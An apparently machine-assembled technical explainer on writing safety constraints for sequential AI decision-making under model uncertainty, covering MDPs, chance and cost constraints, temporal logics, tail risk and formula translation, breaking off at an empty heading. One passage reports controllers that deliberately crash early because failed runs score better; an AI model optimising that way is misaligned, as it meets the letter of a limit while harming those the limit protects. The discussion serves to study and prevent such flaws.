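# Specifying safety constraints for AI decision-making under model uncertainty

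## What a safety constraint on an AI's decisions is, and what can be unknown

A safety constraint is a requirement that an AI system has to meet regardless of how well it does its task. A typical constraint limits the probability of a harmful outcome, such as a crash or an overdose. Constraints are hardest to check for systems that decide step by step, because each decision changes the situation in which the system makes the next one. To check a constraint before the system runs, an engineer needs a model of the system's surroundings that describes what each decision can lead to, and this model is usually part guesswork. Work on the problem draws on formal verification (proving properties of hardware and software), control theory, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which decisions work best.

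The word "safety" covers more than this. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, found no single definition among the participants. Some meant things an engineer can test directly, such as a drone not hitting the ceiling or a car staying under the speed limit. Others meant "avoiding harm". They agreed that context matters. For example, a robot that spills water in a lab does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance. Formal methods start from testable requirements, so somebody still has to translate "avoid harm" into a list of situations to stay out of. A proof that a system avoids those situations is only as useful as the list is accurate and complete.

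### States, actions and policies

The standard model for step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues define it by a finite set of states, including an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a function that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that nothing earlier affects what happens next. An action is something the agent, the system that makes the decisions, can do in a state. The function P(s, a, s′) gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For any s and a, these probabilities add up to 1 across all next states.

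A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, given what has happened so far. It may depend only on the current state or on the whole history, and it may choose actions at random with set probabilities. Once the designer fixes a policy, only chance determines what happens in the model, so the designer can calculate the probability of a crash.

For example, a delivery robot might have two routes to its destination. The short route is busy, and a trip along it ends in delivery, a return to the start, or a collision. The long route is quiet, and a trip along it ends in delivery or a collision, with at most a 1% chance of collision. The operator wants at least a 95% chance of no collision.

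As an MDP, this errand has three states: at the start, delivered, and collided. At the start, the robot chooses between the actions "short" and "long". The other two states end the errand. One policy is to always take the short route. Another is to take the short route first, then the long one if the robot ends up back at the start. This second policy needs memory because the robot is in the same state on both departures.

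The operator's 95% applies to the whole errand, not to a single trip. A robot that keeps returning to the start and taking the short route again risks a collision every time, so a route that looks acceptable for one trip may not be acceptable for repeated trips. Asking for 100% wouldn't help, because neither route is guaranteed to be free of collisions, so nobody could show that any policy meets that demand. The long route alone meets the operator's requirement, since its collision risk is 1% and the limit is 5%. The remaining question is how much the robot can use the short route.

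### Why the constraint is separate from the reward

The model represents the agent's goal as a reward, a number attached to each action in each state. The agent usually aims to maximize the expected total reward, often with later rewards counting for less. The robot's reward might fall with every minute it spends on the way, which makes the short route attractive. The constraint rules out some policies regardless of the reward they earn. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes maximizing reward subject to specific safety constraints as a prevalent approach in that field.

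Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each collision is the obvious approach and needs no new methods, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates how awkward that is with a reward that must strike the "correct" trade-off between a pedestrian's life and battery efficiency.

Even an operator who could set a penalty for collisions would run into trouble. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any reward that depends only on the current state and action, some policy that ignores history is always among the best. Leaving random choice aside, the robot has two such policies, always short and always long. Always short is better when the penalty is small, and always long is better when it is large. A policy like "short once, then long" may be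 exactly what a 95% requirement allows, but no penalty makes it the single best policy. As the penalty rises, the best policy switches directly from always short to always long, and at the penalty where it switches, all the policies tie.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a related point about training neural networks, using an example in which no fixed penalty can replace a limit. The problem is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the x whose sine is exactly ε. Replacing the limit with a penalty c means minimising cos x + c sin x instead. The answer is then π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 for every c above 1, which respects the limit but gives up more of the objective than the limit requires. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no value of c gives the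 right x.

Their other complaint may matter more in practice. A finished system either meets a stated limit or doesn't, so outsiders can check and dispute whether it does, and anyone who relaxes the limit has to do so openly. An engineer who lowers a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but the change can pass for routine tuning.

Skalse and Abate also proved a more general result about a rule that ranks policies much as the robot's operator would. The rule ranks policies that fall short of a safety threshold by how safe they are, and policies that reach it by how much reward they earn. No single reward of the usual kind reproduces that ranking, except in a few degenerate cases, such as when every policy reaches the threshold. If the designer only needs one particular policy to rank highest, some reward will achieve that, provided the policy involves no randomness and depends only on the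 current state. The full ranking matters because training on complex tasks often fails to find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the other policies correctly.

Ramirez and colleagues argue against penalties only for non-negotiable requirements and accept them for soft preferences. They also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data. The robot's operator has a similar worry, since a calculated 95% is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it.

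### Chance, and ignorance of the chances

Outcomes in an MDP are partly random, so even a perfect model would give only the odds of how a particular trip down the short route will end. Not knowing those odds is a different problem. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two weather forecasters. One is certain that the chance of rain is 50%. The other estimates 20%, but has so little data that the true figure could easily be different. The first forecaster faces only chance, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty, while the second doesn't know the model itself, which is epistemic uncertainty. Model uncertainty in an MDP is epistemic uncertainty about the true transition probabilities or the structure of the environment.

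The robot's operator faces both kinds of uncertainty at once. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, treat epistemic uncertainty about aleatoric uncertainty as the case that matters most for their models. An engineer can estimate a collision probability from past trips, but the estimate carries statistical error. If an MDP uses the estimate as exact, people using its results can't see that error. Badings and colleagues also note that the best policies are usually very sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. A policy that only just reaches 95% on the estimated probabilities could easily miss it on the true ones. Robust MDPs are meant to address this by replacing the exact probabilities with a set of possible ones.

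Model uncertainty should be kept separate from ordinary chance in a safety requirement because the probability of staying safe, averaged over several models, can be 95% while the probability under the true model, the only one that applies when the robot drives, is well below that. Many Bayesians would still average over the possible models and treat the result as ordinary chance, reasonably arguing that the agent has to act anyway. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reply that an agent often does not have to act yet, and can decline, wait, or find out more. Badings and colleagues make the more basic objection that there is no logical ground for assigning probabilities to the candidate models when nobody has information about how likely they are.

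Collecting more data can remove ignorance, though generally not chance. How much ignorance it removes depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two locations. All the observations come from the first, while a hidden coin toss determines what happens at the second and has no influence on the first. A million observations at the first location leave an observer as ignorant about the second as before, but a single observation at the second would remove that ignorance. Similarly, a long record of trips down the short route may not help in judging the long one.

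We may also not know whether an analysis uses adequate variables and categories, which *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats as a separate kind of uncertainty. For example, the robot's model has no state for a stolen parcel. If theft is a real possibility, adjusting the chances of delivery, return and collision will not add it to the model.

### Three demands that get in each other's way

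A useful method must scale to systems far larger than a robot with three states. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the surroundings already give more than a million combinations, each potentially a separate state.

A language for specifying safety constraints has to be expressive enough for people to state what they require. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes a specification as a precise expression of "what is required, preferred, and prohibited". Its example robot must survey every room, recharge between rounds, bring any dirty cup it finds to the kitchen and keep off the epoxy floor. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time.

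It also has to be robust, meaning that the guarantee must still hold when the model is wrong, within limits the engineer states beforehand. The limits are essential because no guarantee covers every possible mistake, including the missing thieves. Radboud University's *ERC Starting Grants for six research projects* announced the European project DEUCE, which took on scalability, expressiveness and robustness together.

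Progress on one of these can make another harder, mostly by requiring more computation. Tumova and colleagues warn that the amount of computation can rise steeply as systems get larger or requirements get more complicated. The rate of growth depends on the requirement. Badings and colleagues report that, for an ordinary MDP with exact probabilities, finding the policy most likely to reach a given set of states takes polynomial time, which means the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For requirements in general temporal logic, the worst case is doubly exponential, meaning an exponential of an exponential.

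Richer descriptions of what is unknown can also make computation harder. Suilen and colleagues list computing a given policy's worst-case reward as solvable in polynomial time when the uncertain probabilities in different states are independent of one another and the set of possible values is convex. The problem becomes NP-hard when the unknowns can depend on each other across the whole model, as they might if one spell of bad weather made every route more dangerous. No known method for an NP-hard problem stays fast on all large models.

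Requiring both expressiveness and robustness can increase the computation further. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies rich temporal requirements on models that give each probability only as a range. If some ranges include zero, a transition might or might not exist, and checking the requirement becomes a matter of solving a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities. The paper's game for this general case can be exponentially larger than the original model.

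## Writing the requirement as a formula a machine can check

The operator requires the delivery robot to have at least a 95% chance of no collision. This requirement defines an acceptable errand and sets how likely one must be. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) writes such a specification as P≥λ(φ), which means that the formula φ must be true of a run, one complete course of events, with probability at least λ. Here λ is 0.95, and the operator still has to write φ. Much of the reinforcement learning literature limits an average cost instead of using a formula.

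### Average cost and the probability of harm

A constrained MDP assigns each action in each state a cost as well as a reward. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines the problem as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a threshold. For the robot, the cost could be the repair bill.

The main advantage of constraining expected cost is that it makes computation easy. A policy determines how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state, and the expected cost is a weighted sum of those frequencies. If the transition probabilities are known, the problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently, as Lu and Yi (2026) note in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*.

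The trouble is that very different risks can have the same average. Suppose one robot does $1 of damage on every errand, while another does no damage on 99 errands out of 100 and $100 of damage on the remaining one. Both average $1, so a limit on the average accepts both or neither, even if the operator only worries about large bills. A chance constraint limits the probability of a large bill directly:

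P( Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here c is the cost of each step, γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less, d is the budget for the run, and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. This constraint makes computation harder. Whether a run exceeds its budget depends on everything that happened in it, and the policies that meet the constraint generally form a nonconvex set, so the linear program can no longer be used.

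Lu and Yi avoid part of this problem by treating the remaining budget as part of the state. They compute a table of the probability of overspending from each state, remaining budget and time step, calculating each entry from the entries one step later. To keep the table finite, they round budgets down and costs up. This rounding can overestimate the probability of overspending, so a policy whose total cost often ends up just under the limit may fail the test even though it meets the real constraint.

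For a single collision that ends the errand, the two kinds of limit coincide. If a collision costs 1, everything else costs 0, and there is no discounting, the expected cost is simply the probability of a collision. They come apart when a run can be unsafe for many steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out the relation for runs of T + 1 steps. Each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T+1), each safe step costs −δ/(T+1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. Adding this up, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't be larger than the expected number of them, so it is at most δ too. (Discounting loosens this slightly.)

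A policy can meet a probability limit and still fail the same limit on average cost. A robot that strays into the road on 1% of its errands, and stays there for ten steps each time, averages 0.1 unsafe steps per errand. It would fail a limit of 0.05 on that average, although 99% of its errands have no unsafe steps. An average-cost limit can guarantee a probability limit, but it may also rule out policies that the operator would have accepted.

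Limiting the probability of a violation can also lead a controller to cause violations. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that actively do this because failed runs have a low cost. In one simulated environment, failed runs under the standard formulation had an average cost of 0.96, against 16.38 for safe ones. The robot could do the same if its reward fell with every minute on the road and a collision ended the errand. It would then get more reward on average by crashing early in the permitted 5% of runs. The paper proposes optimising the cost of the safe runs only. In the same environment, this raised the average cost of a failed run to 6.85 and left that of a safe run almost unchanged, at 16.23.

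### Linear temporal logic

Requirements about order, such as "recharge before the next delivery", are awkward to express as costs, but linear temporal logic (LTL) can express them directly. LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot has collided". Each step of a run is labelled with the propositions that hold at that step, and a formula is true or false of the whole sequence of labels. The table gives the operators and some common patterns, where ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then".

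| Formula | Plain reading | Example for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| X a | a holds at the next step | After this step, the door is shut |
| F a | a holds now or at some later step | The parcel arrives eventually |
| G a | a holds now and at every later step | The robot never collides |
| a U b | b holds at some point, and a holds at every step before that | No collision until delivery |
| G F a | a keeps coming true, without end | The robot keeps returning to its charger |
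| F G a | From some point on, a holds for good | The robot ends up parked |
| G (a → F b) | Whenever a holds, b holds then or later | Every call for help gets a response |

Tumova and colleagues need only X and U as basic temporal operators. F a is short for "true U a", and G a is short for ¬F ¬a, meaning that a never fails.

The obvious formula for the robot, G ¬collided ("never collide"), does not require it to deliver anything. If the robot can wait at the start, it can satisfy the formula with certainty by waiting forever. Lamport gives the same example for computer programs in *Liveness*, where a rule that two processes must never use a shared resource at the same time is trivially satisfied if no process ever uses it.

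The formula ¬collided U delivered, "no collision until delivered", rules this out because "until" requires the delivery to happen. In the robot's model, the two formulas differ only on errands that go on forever without a collision or a delivery. A robot that also had to drive home would need a different formula, since "until" does not restrict anything after the delivery.

This fix changes what the 95% means. Under "never collide", only collisions count toward the permitted 5%, but under "no collision until delivered", a parcel that never arrives counts as much as a crash. An operator who wants to treat the two failures differently could set two thresholds, perhaps 95% for G ¬collided and 90% for F delivered.

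### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists call "never collide" a safety property and "the parcel arrives eventually" a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as the set of infinite runs that satisfy it. It is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run that satisfies it. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) calls such a beginning a bad prefix. For "never collide", any finite beginning that includes a collision is a bad prefix.

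A liveness property has no bad prefixes, meaning that any finite start of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. For example, a robot that has waited for a year can still satisfy the formula F delivered by delivering tomorrow.

Many useful requirements are neither purely safety nor purely liveness properties, and "until" is Alpern and Schneider's own example. It combines a safety property, no collision before delivery, with a liveness property, eventual delivery. They proved that every property can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part consists of all runs that have no bad prefix. Some of these runs may still violate the property, such as the one in which the robot waits forever, and the liveness part excludes exactly those.

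The formal meaning of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one. A robot that stays put is dangerous if someone's life depends on the parcel, yet it meets every formal safety property that concerns only its driving. The practical advantage of safety properties is that a monitor can report a violation as soon as it happens. No monitor can report from observation alone that a robot will never deliver. The same difference limits which properties anyone can learn from finite data.

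Adding a deadline removes the difficulty. Lamport points out that "the program ends within a billion years" is a safety property, because watching for a billion years would settle whether it holds. Likewise, 30 minutes without a delivery is a bad prefix for "delivered within 30 minutes". With a deadline, "no collision until delivered" becomes a safety property too. A deadline also seems better for most physical tasks, since an operator who wants a delivery "eventually" usually has a latest acceptable time in mind.

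### From formula to automaton to product

An MDP's state often omits the history needed to check a formula. Suppose the operator allows at most one departure down the short route per errand. In LTL this is G (short → X G ¬short), meaning that after the robot departs down the short route once, it never does so again. The robot's state at the start doesn't show whether it has already used its one allowed departure.

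*Automata with Generalized Rabin Pairs for Probabilistic Model Checking and LTL Synthesis* (2013) lists the three standard steps for checking an LTL formula on an MDP. For the robot's rule they go as follows.

1. Turn the formula into a deterministic automaton, a small machine that reads the run one label at a time and always has exactly one next state. This one needs three states: no short departure so far, one, and more than one. The last means that the robot has broken the rule, and the automaton never leaves it.
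2. Combine the automaton with the MDP into a product. Each state of the product is a pair, such as "at the start, one short departure so far". The MDP and the automaton have three states each, so there are nine pairs. The transition probabilities carry over from the MDP, and the automaton's half of the pair simply follows along.
3. Solve the product. The robot breaks the rule exactly when it reaches a pair with "more than one", so the probability of breaking the rule is the probability of reaching one of those pairs.

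The product turns a question about whole histories into one about reaching certain states, which efficient algorithms can answer. It also simplifies policies. The policy "short once, then long" needs memory in the original MDP, but in the product it depends only on the current state, which records the earlier trip.

For "no collision until delivered", the automaton also has three states: undecided, satisfied and failed. They match the MDP's own states, so the product is no larger than the MDP. Here we calculate the probability of reaching "satisfied". Kupferman and Vardi call such formulas co-safety formulas, because every run that satisfies one has a finite good prefix, which guarantees that the formula holds whatever follows. A formula such as "keep returning to the charger" has neither good nor bad prefixes. Its automaton has to track which states the run visits infinitely often, and the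 product then needs more computationally demanding algorithms.

The product multiplies the size of the MDP by the size of the automaton, which can be very large. According to *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020), an LTL formula of length n yields a deterministic automaton with up to about 2^(2ⁿ) states, ignoring constants. That is 256 states for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5. Kupferman and Vardi found that restricting the formulas to safety properties doesn't avoid this growth if the automaton has to recognise every bad prefix.

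They avoid one of the two exponentials by building a smaller automaton that catches at least one bad prefix of every violating run but may miss others. For natural safety formulas, it is no harder to build than the usual automaton for general LTL. However, it may be nondeterministic, meaning that it can guess between several next states. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) notes that an MDP needs some degree of determinism in the automaton. This is because a correct guess may depend on how later chance events turn out, which the agent can't know when it acts. The reduction therefore doesn't carry over directly to systems like the robot.

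The worst case seems to be rare in practice. The same survey reports that LTL formulas for systems with chance tend to be simpler than those for hardware, and that model checkers, the programs that carry out these steps, include ready-made automata for the most common formulas. But it gives the lack of small enough automata as one of the main reasons the formulas stayed simple, so the good experience so far is weak evidence that complicated requirements would be practical to check.

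The agent's goal can be a formula as well. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) builds a double product that tracks a goal and a safety requirement together. In its five-state example, half of the runs begin where the agent can meet both if it meets the safety requirement first, and the other half begin where it can meet only one. The safety requirement has to hold with probability 0.9. The best policy depends on whether the agent has already met the safety requirement, and where the agent can meet only one, it chooses the goal at random 20% of the time. It meets the safety requirement with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and the goal with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

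Joining the two formulas with "and" and maximising the probability of the result works badly in this example. Where the agent must pick between them, it can never satisfy both, so every choice there scores the same. An agent that always picked the goal would tie for best while meeting the safety requirement only half the time.

### Probabilities inside the formula

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) allows probability thresholds inside the formula, whereas an LTL specification has a single threshold outside it. For example, P≥0.95[G P≥0.9[F charger]] requires a 95% chance that the robot never enters a state where its chance of reaching the charger is below 90%. LTL can't express this because its formulas are evaluated on single runs, and a single run doesn't show how likely the alternatives were.

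However, PCTL requires a separate probability threshold for every temporal operator, according to the grammar in *On Probabilistic ω-Pushdown Systems, and ω-Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2022). In LTL, "deliver, and after that reach the charger" is F (delivered ∧ F charger), where ∧ means "and". The closest PCTL formula is P≥0.95[F (delivered ∧ P≥0.95[F charger])]. It requires at least a 95% chance of reaching a state where the delivery is done and the chance of then reaching the charger is at least 95%. That guarantees only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, for the whole sequence. A larger logic, PCTL*, removes the restriction and contains both kinds of formula.

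The restriction makes checking faster. *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2010) reports that the time needed to check a PCTL formula grows only linearly with the formula's length. PCTL can also express simple deadlines, using a version of "until" that limits the number of steps, which *Bounded Satisfiability for PCTL* (2012) includes.

For an MDP, someone must also decide which policies the threshold applies to. *Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (2016) gives the standard definition, in which the formula holds only if every policy meets the threshold. That is the right test for an agent that might do anything the model allows, but a designer who is choosing the policy needs only one that meets the threshold.

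A specification can also include both average costs and temporal formulas. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes the property language of PRISM, a leading model checker, which has one operator for probabilities and another for expected rewards or costs. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), researchers later added specifications with several objectives, which enabled applications in scheduling and planning. The robot's operator could then limit both the probability of a collision and the expected delivery time.

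### Distances and deadlines

LTL and PCTL work with yes-or-no propositions and discrete steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or distance, and attaches time intervals to its operators. With time in minutes, "always stay at least half a metre from people, and deliver within 20 minutes" is written as G (distance ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,20] delivered.

STL can also measure by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. For G (distance ≥ 0.5), Tumova and colleagues take the smallest value of distance − 0.5 along the trajectory. A robot whose closest approach is 0.7 metres has a margin of 0.2, and one whose closest approach is 0.4 metres has a margin of −0.1. For "eventually" the margin is the largest value, and for "and" it is the smaller of the two parts' margins. The literature calls this margin "robustness", but it is unrelated to whether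 a guarantee still holds when the model is wrong, because a trajectory can have a wide margin in a simulation that gets the traffic completely wrong.

Because STL works in a continuous setting, verifying a formula, or finding a controller that satisfies it, is generally undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Both problems are generally decidable for LTL. Metric temporal logic is a compromise that keeps STL's time intervals but uses yes-or-no propositions, as LTL does.

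### Rules that conflict

All of these logics work poorly when no behaviour satisfies every requirement. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car on a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. Obeying the limit and keeping up with traffic may each raise the risk of an accident.

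A rulebook ranks its rules. Each rule measures violations in its own units, such as impact energy for collisions. The designer can give one rule strict priority over another, rank the two equally, or leave them incomparable, as with damage to property and harm to animals. A trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-priority rule.

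Wongpiromsarn extends this to uncertain outcomes by giving each rule a measure of risk and a threshold, and counting only the risk above the threshold. Without the threshold, the car would keep reducing a tiny collision risk and never get to passenger comfort. When the rules conflict, the ranking still selects a trajectory, but that trajectory may break a safety rule. Anyone who needs a hard limit has to check separately that the chosen trajectory's risk stays below the threshold.

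### Tail risk, comparisons and counterfactuals

A limit on the probability of harm does not restrict how bad the harm can be. Suppose two robots each do damage on 5 errands out of 100. The first robot does $100 of damage each time, while the second does $100 of damage four times and $10,000 once. Both would just pass a 5% limit.

Value at risk (VaR) at the 95% level is the smallest amount that the bill stays within on at least 95% of errands. Here it is zero for both robots. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), roughly the average over the worst 5%, does separate them. It is $100 for the robot with the small bills and $2,080 for the other. The general formula, which also covers cases where the worst 5% has no clean boundary, is

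CVaR_α(f) = min over β of β + E[max(f − β, 0)] / (1 − α)

where f is the random cost and α is the level, 0.95 in this case. CVaR suits harms that vary in size, although an estimate of it depends heavily on rare events, about which there is usually little data.

Some requirements, called hyperproperties, compare runs with one another. For example, an operator might demand that the chance of a collision be the same whether the person crossing the road is on foot or in a wheelchair. No single run can violate this requirement, so neither LTL nor a cost per run can express it. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* deals with requirements of this type.

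Other requirements compare what the agent does with what would have happened otherwise. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme, gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. There are at least two ways to read this. Suppose that 10 out of 100 patients would die without treatment, and that a treatment saves those 10 but kills 10 others. A limit on the increase in deaths allows the treatment, because the death rate hasn't changed, but a limit on the number of people it kills who would otherwise have lived may not.

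*Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) introduces a temporal logic that can express both readings. Its interventional formulas concern the probability of an outcome after a change, such as a switch to another policy. Its counterfactual formulas describe how a run that has already happened would have gone with the change.

An MDP is enough to compare death rates under two policies, but counterfactual formulas also need a causal model. If the robot collides on the short route, the MDP gives the general risk of the long route, but not whether the robot would have collided there too on this errand. It might have if faulty brakes caused the collision, but probably not if a careless cyclist did. Both explanations can fit the same transition probabilities, so more data on how often each route ends in a collision will not settle which is right.

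Somebody also has to choose the default action to compare against. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm relative to this default, which need not be "do nothing". When a doctor asks whether a treatment harmed a patient, the natural comparison is often the standard treatment. The paper offers no general method for choosing the default, and the choice can decide the result. For example, if the parcel contains urgent medicine, doing nothing is so harmful that almost any driving looks acceptable by comparison.

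### Choosing a language

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares the policy rankings that 17 ways of stating an objective can produce. It concludes that none is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. An LTL formula, for example, is either true or false for each run. If nothing is left to chance, each policy therefore scores 0 or 1, and no LTL formula can rank three such policies from best to worst. Rewards can rank them, but no average of scores for individual runs can express "at least 50%, and anything above that is equally good". That requires a threshold applied after the averaging, such as the λ in P≥λ(φ). The comparison covers only policies that ignore history, so it leaves out some of the policies that matter for the robot.

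The choice therefore depends mostly on the harm and on what the engineer knows. If harms differ greatly in size, a yes-or-no formula discards important information, and a limit on CVaR is probably better. A counterfactual bound is only worth writing if somebody can defend the causal model behind it. For a requirement like the robot's, a safety formula with a deadline and a probability threshold is a sensible default. Operators can see violations in the record of a run, and checking the formula means calculating the probability of reaching a bad state, which engineers can do even when they know the transition probabilities only approximately.

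## Checking that the formula says what people meant

A verification tool checks only the formula it is given. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study of how people misunderstand LTL, warns that the tools have no safeguard against a formula that doesn't express what its writer meant. Faster proving doesn't fix this. As AI takes over more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to audit.

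The robot's operator could get a formula from an expert who writes it, a language model that translates it from ordinary language, or an algorithm that infers it from examples of behaviour.

### Experts

The main advantage of an expert is that they can ask what the operator meant. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is followed by a grant", which could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step, or at some later step. However, experts are scarce and expensive, and *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) notes that many organisations skip formal analysis or use it for only a few requirements.

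Asking other people to read the finished formula is a weak check. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether 62 people could tell if a specification in signal temporal logic guaranteed that a team would win a simple game of capture the flag. Each person judged 30 cases with three possible answers and got 45% right on average. They tended to accept specifications, so they did worst on the faulty ones, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. Only 13 participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Familiarity improved accuracy, but participants who were familiar with formal methods also tended to be overconfident.

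### Translation by language models

Translating a requirement into a formula means getting the logical structure right, such as "always A or B", and tying A and B to states in the model of the environment. Researchers call the second task grounding, and it is much harder. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of both. In one test sentence, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become the action search(wine_glass). On the paper's three new datasets, the best of three systems got the structure right every time, but only 46–60% of its complete formulas were correct, compared with 26–38% for the other two. The sentences came from just 43 templates, and the language models were small and are now old.

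Newcomb and Ochoa used real requirements instead. They took 15 from published software documents, had six language models translate each one five times, and judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand. First-try accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. With five tries, the models produced at least one correct formula for 87–93% of the requirements, but somebody still has to recognise the correct one. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and defining a proposition badly (29). In another 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system had broken the requirement.

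That last error is the most dangerous because the formula looks fine. One requirement permits manual override except during two conditions, e and h. A typical translation was G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p), where a means that automatic mode is active and p that override is permitted. If e or h holds, the left side is false, so the implication is true whether or not override is permitted, and the formula doesn't forbid override during e or h as the requirement intended. Only 17% of the translations of this requirement were correct.

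All six models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since appeared, so accuracy has probably improved. But better models can't remove ambiguity from the requirements. In "whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", the condition could mean that a and b are both false or that at least one of them is. Andresel and colleagues' tool looks up similar sentences in a library of worked examples before it translates, and changing the stored example changed how it interpreted this sentence. On a set of 36 hard sentences, the tool matched the experts' reading 75% of the time when the library contained close matches, and 50% when it didn't. Counting other plausible readings as correct raised the 50% to 64%. An operator who uses such a library should therefore decide what the stored examples mean, since they can determine how the tool interprets a requirement that nobody may have noticed was ambiguous.

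### Learning from demonstrations

An algorithm can also look for a formula that is true of recorded good behaviour and false of recorded bad behaviour. Recordings often contain errors, for example because a sensor failed. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) presents a method for this case. The method treats a recording as a table that shows which propositions held at each step.

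1. Choose a number k, the most entries that could be wrong in one recording. Around each recording, build the set of all traces that differ from it in at most k entries. A recording with two steps and two propositions has four entries, so for k = 1 the set has five traces, counting the recording itself.
2. Look for a formula that fits at least one trace from every set. A trace from a good recording fits if the formula is true of it, and a trace from a bad recording fits if the formula is false.
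3. Allow a few sets to have no fitting trace, up to a stated share, and prefer the shortest formula that stays within this limit.

This becomes an optimisation problem that a standard solver can handle, with yes-or-no variables that include one for each candidate trace. The sets of candidates grow quickly as more errors are allowed. A recording of ten steps with three propositions has 30 entries, which gives 31 candidates if at most one entry could be wrong and almost 32,000 if at most four could be.

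Fahim and colleagues tested the method by generating traces from a known formula and then adding errors. In a heating and cooling example, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of four tests, the method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied". This learned rule reverses the true one and omits the temperature and the timing. A system that never cools any room satisfies the learned rule and can break the true one.

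On six other common patterns, the method recovered part of the temporal structure in five cases, but never the exact formula. For "never x", it returned "not x at the start", which for the robot would turn "never collide" into "don't begin the errand in a collision". A learned formula is therefore best treated as a draft. The new method is still an improvement on the older one it was compared with, which treats the recordings as accurate and returned "always x". The new method's weakness probably follows from its design. A formula only has to fit one version of each recording, so more formulas fit when there is more uncertainty, and the method then chooses among them by preferring short ones.

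### Can any policy satisfy it?

Suppose the operator adds a rule that the robot must stop when a person is near. The correct formula is G(near → X stopped). Someone might mistakenly write G(near ∧ X stopped), which requires a person to be near at every step. A satisfiability checker, a program that looks for any run that makes a formula true, would accept this because such a run is conceivable, even though no policy can keep a person near the robot all the time.

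The check has to include the model of the environment. A model checker can use the product of the automaton and the MDP to calculate the highest probability with which any policy satisfies the formula. If that probability is below the required λ, the formula, the threshold or the model has to change, although the result doesn't show which. This makes formulas that are too strict fairly easy to catch, because every policy fails them, but formulas that are too weak pass and need other checks.

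### Does it hold trivially?

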